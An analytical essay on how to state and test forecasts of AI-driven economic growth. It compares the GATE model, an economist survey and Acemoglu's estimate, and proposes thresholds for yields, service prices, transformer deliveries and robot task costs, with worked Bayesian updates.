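A forecast's conditions can postpone its test indefinitely. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between two researchers, one gives explosive growth a 65 percent chance and the other gives it 10 to 20 percent. They define explosive growth by its size and its duration, which must be at least a decade. But the 65 percent applies to an era in which AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, with no date for when that era starts. Slow growth before then is not evidence against either researcher's estimate.

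Finally, forecasters should state what would count against their forecasts. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the beginning of 2025, does this better than most. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 percent of economic activity. The essay predicts that if this were only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of its indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence against such a short timeline. However, some indicators have no threshold, such as whether a new model "consistently wows people", which two readers could easily judge differently.

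The best model for wording a forecast question is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). They asked respondents for the average yearly growth of US real GDP from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030. They gave the formula, named the official data they will use, and told respondents to enter −100 percent if human economic activity ceases. Some respondents entered −100 percent in their pessimistic 2050 forecasts because they gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance.

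### Three published forecasts

Cunningham's table covers fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Eleven fall between 0.1 and 3 points. Some forecasts are for total factor productivity and others for output per worker or GDP, so they are not strictly comparable, but the differences between these measures are small compared with the range.

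| | Epoch AI's GATE model | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Daron Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Growth of about 30% a year | Growth of 2.5% a year, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid | At most 0.71% more total factor productivity in ten years |
| Date | By 2035 | 2025 to 2030 | About 2024 to 2034 |
| Place | World | United States | United States |
| Main condition | Society invests the best possible amount in AI | None for the 2.5% | AI gets no better than it was |

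GATE is a model of how investment in computing leads to automation and growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe it as an attempt to bridge the gap between economists and people who work on AI. With its standard settings, it reaches full automation in 2034, when world output is ten times as large as at the start. That is average growth of about 29 percent a year over nine years.

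This is less of a forecast than it looks. Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, says he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The model assumes that a planner invests whatever amount is best for households in the long run, which was about $25 trillion for 2025. The five big technology companies discussed earlier spent less than 2 percent of that on all their capital projects. Because actual investment has not met the model's main condition, slow growth in 2035 would not show that the model is wrong about what such an investment would achieve.

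Acemoglu's estimate has the opposite problem. In Cunningham's summary, it assumes that AI can help with 20 percent of tasks, that firms will find this profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those, and that it saves 27 percent of the labour cost. Multiplying these gives a saving of 1.2 percent of labour costs, or about 0.7 percent of all costs, since labour is a little over half of the total. Cunningham objects that this extrapolates only from the AI that existed at the time. AI has improved a great deal since, so if growth accelerated, Acemoglu could fairly say that his estimate was about earlier AI.

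The survey avoids both problems by asking for forecasts with and without conditions. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home faster and more reliably than most people. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. If it happens, their median forecast is 3.3 percent growth to 2030 and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that the United States last had more than 3.5 percent growth over ten years from 1992 to 2001. So even in the rapid scenario, the economists expect growth about as fast as in the late-1990s boom.

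Their written reasons include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. They may be right, but the sample is small and self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and the final results use answers from 69 economists. A median also doesn't show unlikely but extreme outcomes. If everyone in a group gave a 14 percent chance to 20 percent growth and otherwise expected 2 percent, the median forecast would still be 2 percent.

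#### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. But Karger and colleagues find in their survey that most of the disagreement among experts remains when the experts all assume the same progress in AI.

The two claims could both be right because they are about different groups. Cunningham compares published papers, several of which assume that AI stops improving, whereas everyone in the survey had to consider the same three scenarios. The series to watch depend on whether the dispute is about capabilities or economic effects. If it is about capabilities, robot task costs should settle much of it. If it is about economic effects, economists who expect both capable robots and 3.3 percent growth have no reason to change their minds when robots get cheap, and only service prices and output could convince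 them.

### What the forecasts imply for the four series

None of the three forecasts mentions all four series, so the implications in this table are inferences.

| Series | GATE | Surveyed economists | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long real yields | More than ten points higher, as soon as investors believe it | No visible change | No visible change |
| Service prices relative to wages | Fast fall before 2034 | No fast fall by 2030 or 2050 | No visible change by 2034 |
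| Transformers | About five times today's orders by around 2030 | Little constraint | No constraint |
| Robot task costs | Below wages for nearly all tasks by 2034 | Above wages for many tasks in 2030, with 86% probability | No constraint |

The figure for yields comes from the survey estimates, in which yields rise about half a point for each point of expected growth. Yields would rise that much only if investors were certain of GATE's path. They have not risen that much, which shows that investors do not believe GATE's path, but not that the path is wrong.

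If the United States shares fully in the tenfold growth and each unit of output needs half as much electricity as now, US electricity use would grow fivefold by 2034, or about 20 percent a year. At the replacement rate used in the earlier example, utilities would need to order transformers equal to about 22 percent of the existing stock every year, roughly five times as many as they need now. Manufacturers would have to deliver most of these transformers several years before 2034.

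The surveyed economists expect care and service jobs to rise from 46 percent of the labour force in 2025 to 52.5 percent in 2050, or to 57 percent if AI progress is rapid. In the rapid case, they expect skilled trade and industrial jobs to fall to 8 percent. This shift toward services is what Baumol predicted, and it would be hard to reconcile with service prices that fell quickly relative to wages for many years.

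The survey's rapid scenario only loosely implies cheap robots, because it counts a capability as achieved if computing costs no more than a professional's salary, and this leaves out the cost of the robot. A separate question is whether a household robot on sale in 2030 will do four out of five chores, such as laundry and cooking, as well as the median person and with more than 99 percent reliability. This comes close to a test of robot task costs, but it sets no price.

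A long transformer queue is consistent with all three forecasts. GDP data also can't distinguish the two slower forecasts from each other soon. Given the usual swings in yearly growth, a five-year average has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The economists' 2.5 and 3.3 percent are therefore too close to tell apart by 2030, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be undetectable even after a century.

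### Moving thresholds, wide searches and late arrivals

People can defend even a precise forecast against any result if they choose the test afterwards. Once the 30-year real yield has reached 2.75 percent, someone can declare that 2.5 percent was the important level. People can also choose the dates afterwards. Suppose a yield starts the year at 3 percent and wanders with a standard deviation of one point a year. The chance that it ends the year above 4 percent is 16 percent, but the chance that it goes above 4 percent at some time during the year is about twice as high. An observer who did not say in advance which of these counts can therefore double the rate of false alarms without noticing.

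AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) proposes two sensible indicators but gives no threshold amount or date for either. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and tradespeople hold up, that would support Acemoglu. If wage gaps between occupations shrink as AI spreads, that would support the fast forecasts. Without thresholds, both sides could claim a small narrowing of wage gaps in 2028 as support.

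Searching many series for one that moves has the same effect. If each of twenty service prices has a 5 percent chance of an unusual fall for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least one falls is 64 percent. Presenting the recent drop in tax preparation prices without the other services would be an example. The remedy is to name the series beforehand or to require a much rarer result from each. A surprising fall found by searching is still a good reason to make a prediction about next year's data.

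Delay is the hardest excuse to judge because it is often true. AI Frontiers reports that electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20. It concedes that sceptics were "winning on points" in May 2026, but adds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, especially when effects are slow to appear. That argument holds only if the evidence was not yet due. If a forecaster gives a transition a 50 percent chance and expects that, if it is coming, a clear sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing each year, then after five years without one the likelihood ratio is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, and the probability should fall to about 25 percent. A forecaster who still says 50 percent and has only postponed every date by five years has ignored this evidence.

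The 2025 essay on AGI timelines makes a milder version of the excuse, saying that slow adoption because of regulation or inertia would not necessarily be evidence against fast progress towards AGI. This is reasonable for a forecast of what AI can do, but not for a forecast of economic growth, which requires firms to use the AI.

Economists who forecast slow growth can also use delay to excuse a wrong forecast. One who expects 2.5 percent growth because adoption takes decades could explain away a boom in 2040 as late adoption. The survey largely prevents this because it also collects growth forecasts for 2045 to 2050.

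### A worked specification

One example is a forecast that US real GDP will grow by an average of at least 10 percent a year from the start of 2032 to the start of 2037, unless war or a ban on labour-replacing AI prevents it. Lower growth would refute the forecast in 2037. The four indicators could provide an earlier test in 2031 if everyone agreed now on rules for interpreting them.

| Series | Threshold | Date | Rule |
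|---|---|---|---|
| Long real yields | 10-year TIPS yield averages above 5% | All trading days in 2030 | Void if the price of insuring against a US default has doubled since 2026 |
| Service prices | Services CPI without rents and energy falls at least 3% a year relative to the Employment Cost Index | December 2027 to December 2030 | Four of six services must also fall relative to pay: tax preparation, physicians, hospitals, tuition, vehicle repair and personal care. Void if pay falls after inflation |
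| Transformers | Yearly US deliveries of power transformers, by capacity, reach 2.8 times their 2026 level | 2030 | Lead times only identify the stage: longer than in 2026 is early, under a year is late |
| Robot task costs | Robots undercut local workers in at least 12 of 20 fixed tasks, with at most two minutes of human help an hour | Two test rounds in a row by the end of 2030 | Includes secret sites. Void if independent tests have not begun by the end of 2028 |

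Five percent is above the 4.3 percent that 10-year TIPS reached in January 2000, so an ordinary boom should not be enough to reach it. The threshold is also very demanding. If investors gave this forecast an even chance, the 10-year yield would rise by only about 1.5 points, based on the survey estimate of how yields respond to growth. A yield below 5 percent is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast.

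A 3 percent yearly fall in service prices is at least three times the recent rate. The transformer figure is roughly what utilities would need if yearly growth in electricity use rose from 2 to 10 percent.

The last step is to write down how likely each result would be if the forecast were right, and how likely if it were wrong. These probabilities are rough judgements, and readers should replace them with their own before the data arrive.

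| Series | Chance of meeting the threshold if the forecast is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio if met | Ratio if not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long real yields | 25% | 5% | 5 | 0.79 |
| Service prices | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
| Transformers | 40% | 4% | 10 | 0.63 |
| Robot task costs | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |

Long real yields and transformer lead times share a cause, so when both tests have the same result, only the transformer ratio counts. A void test has a ratio of 1. Sales figures and robot prices are not acceptable substitutes for missing robot tests.

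If none of the four indicators meets its threshold, someone who initially gave the forecast a 10 percent probability should lower it to just below 2 percent. If only robot task costs meet theirs, the probability rises to 34 percent, because cheap robots would remove one large obstacle to the forecast, while transformer lead times and unchanged service prices would still count against it.
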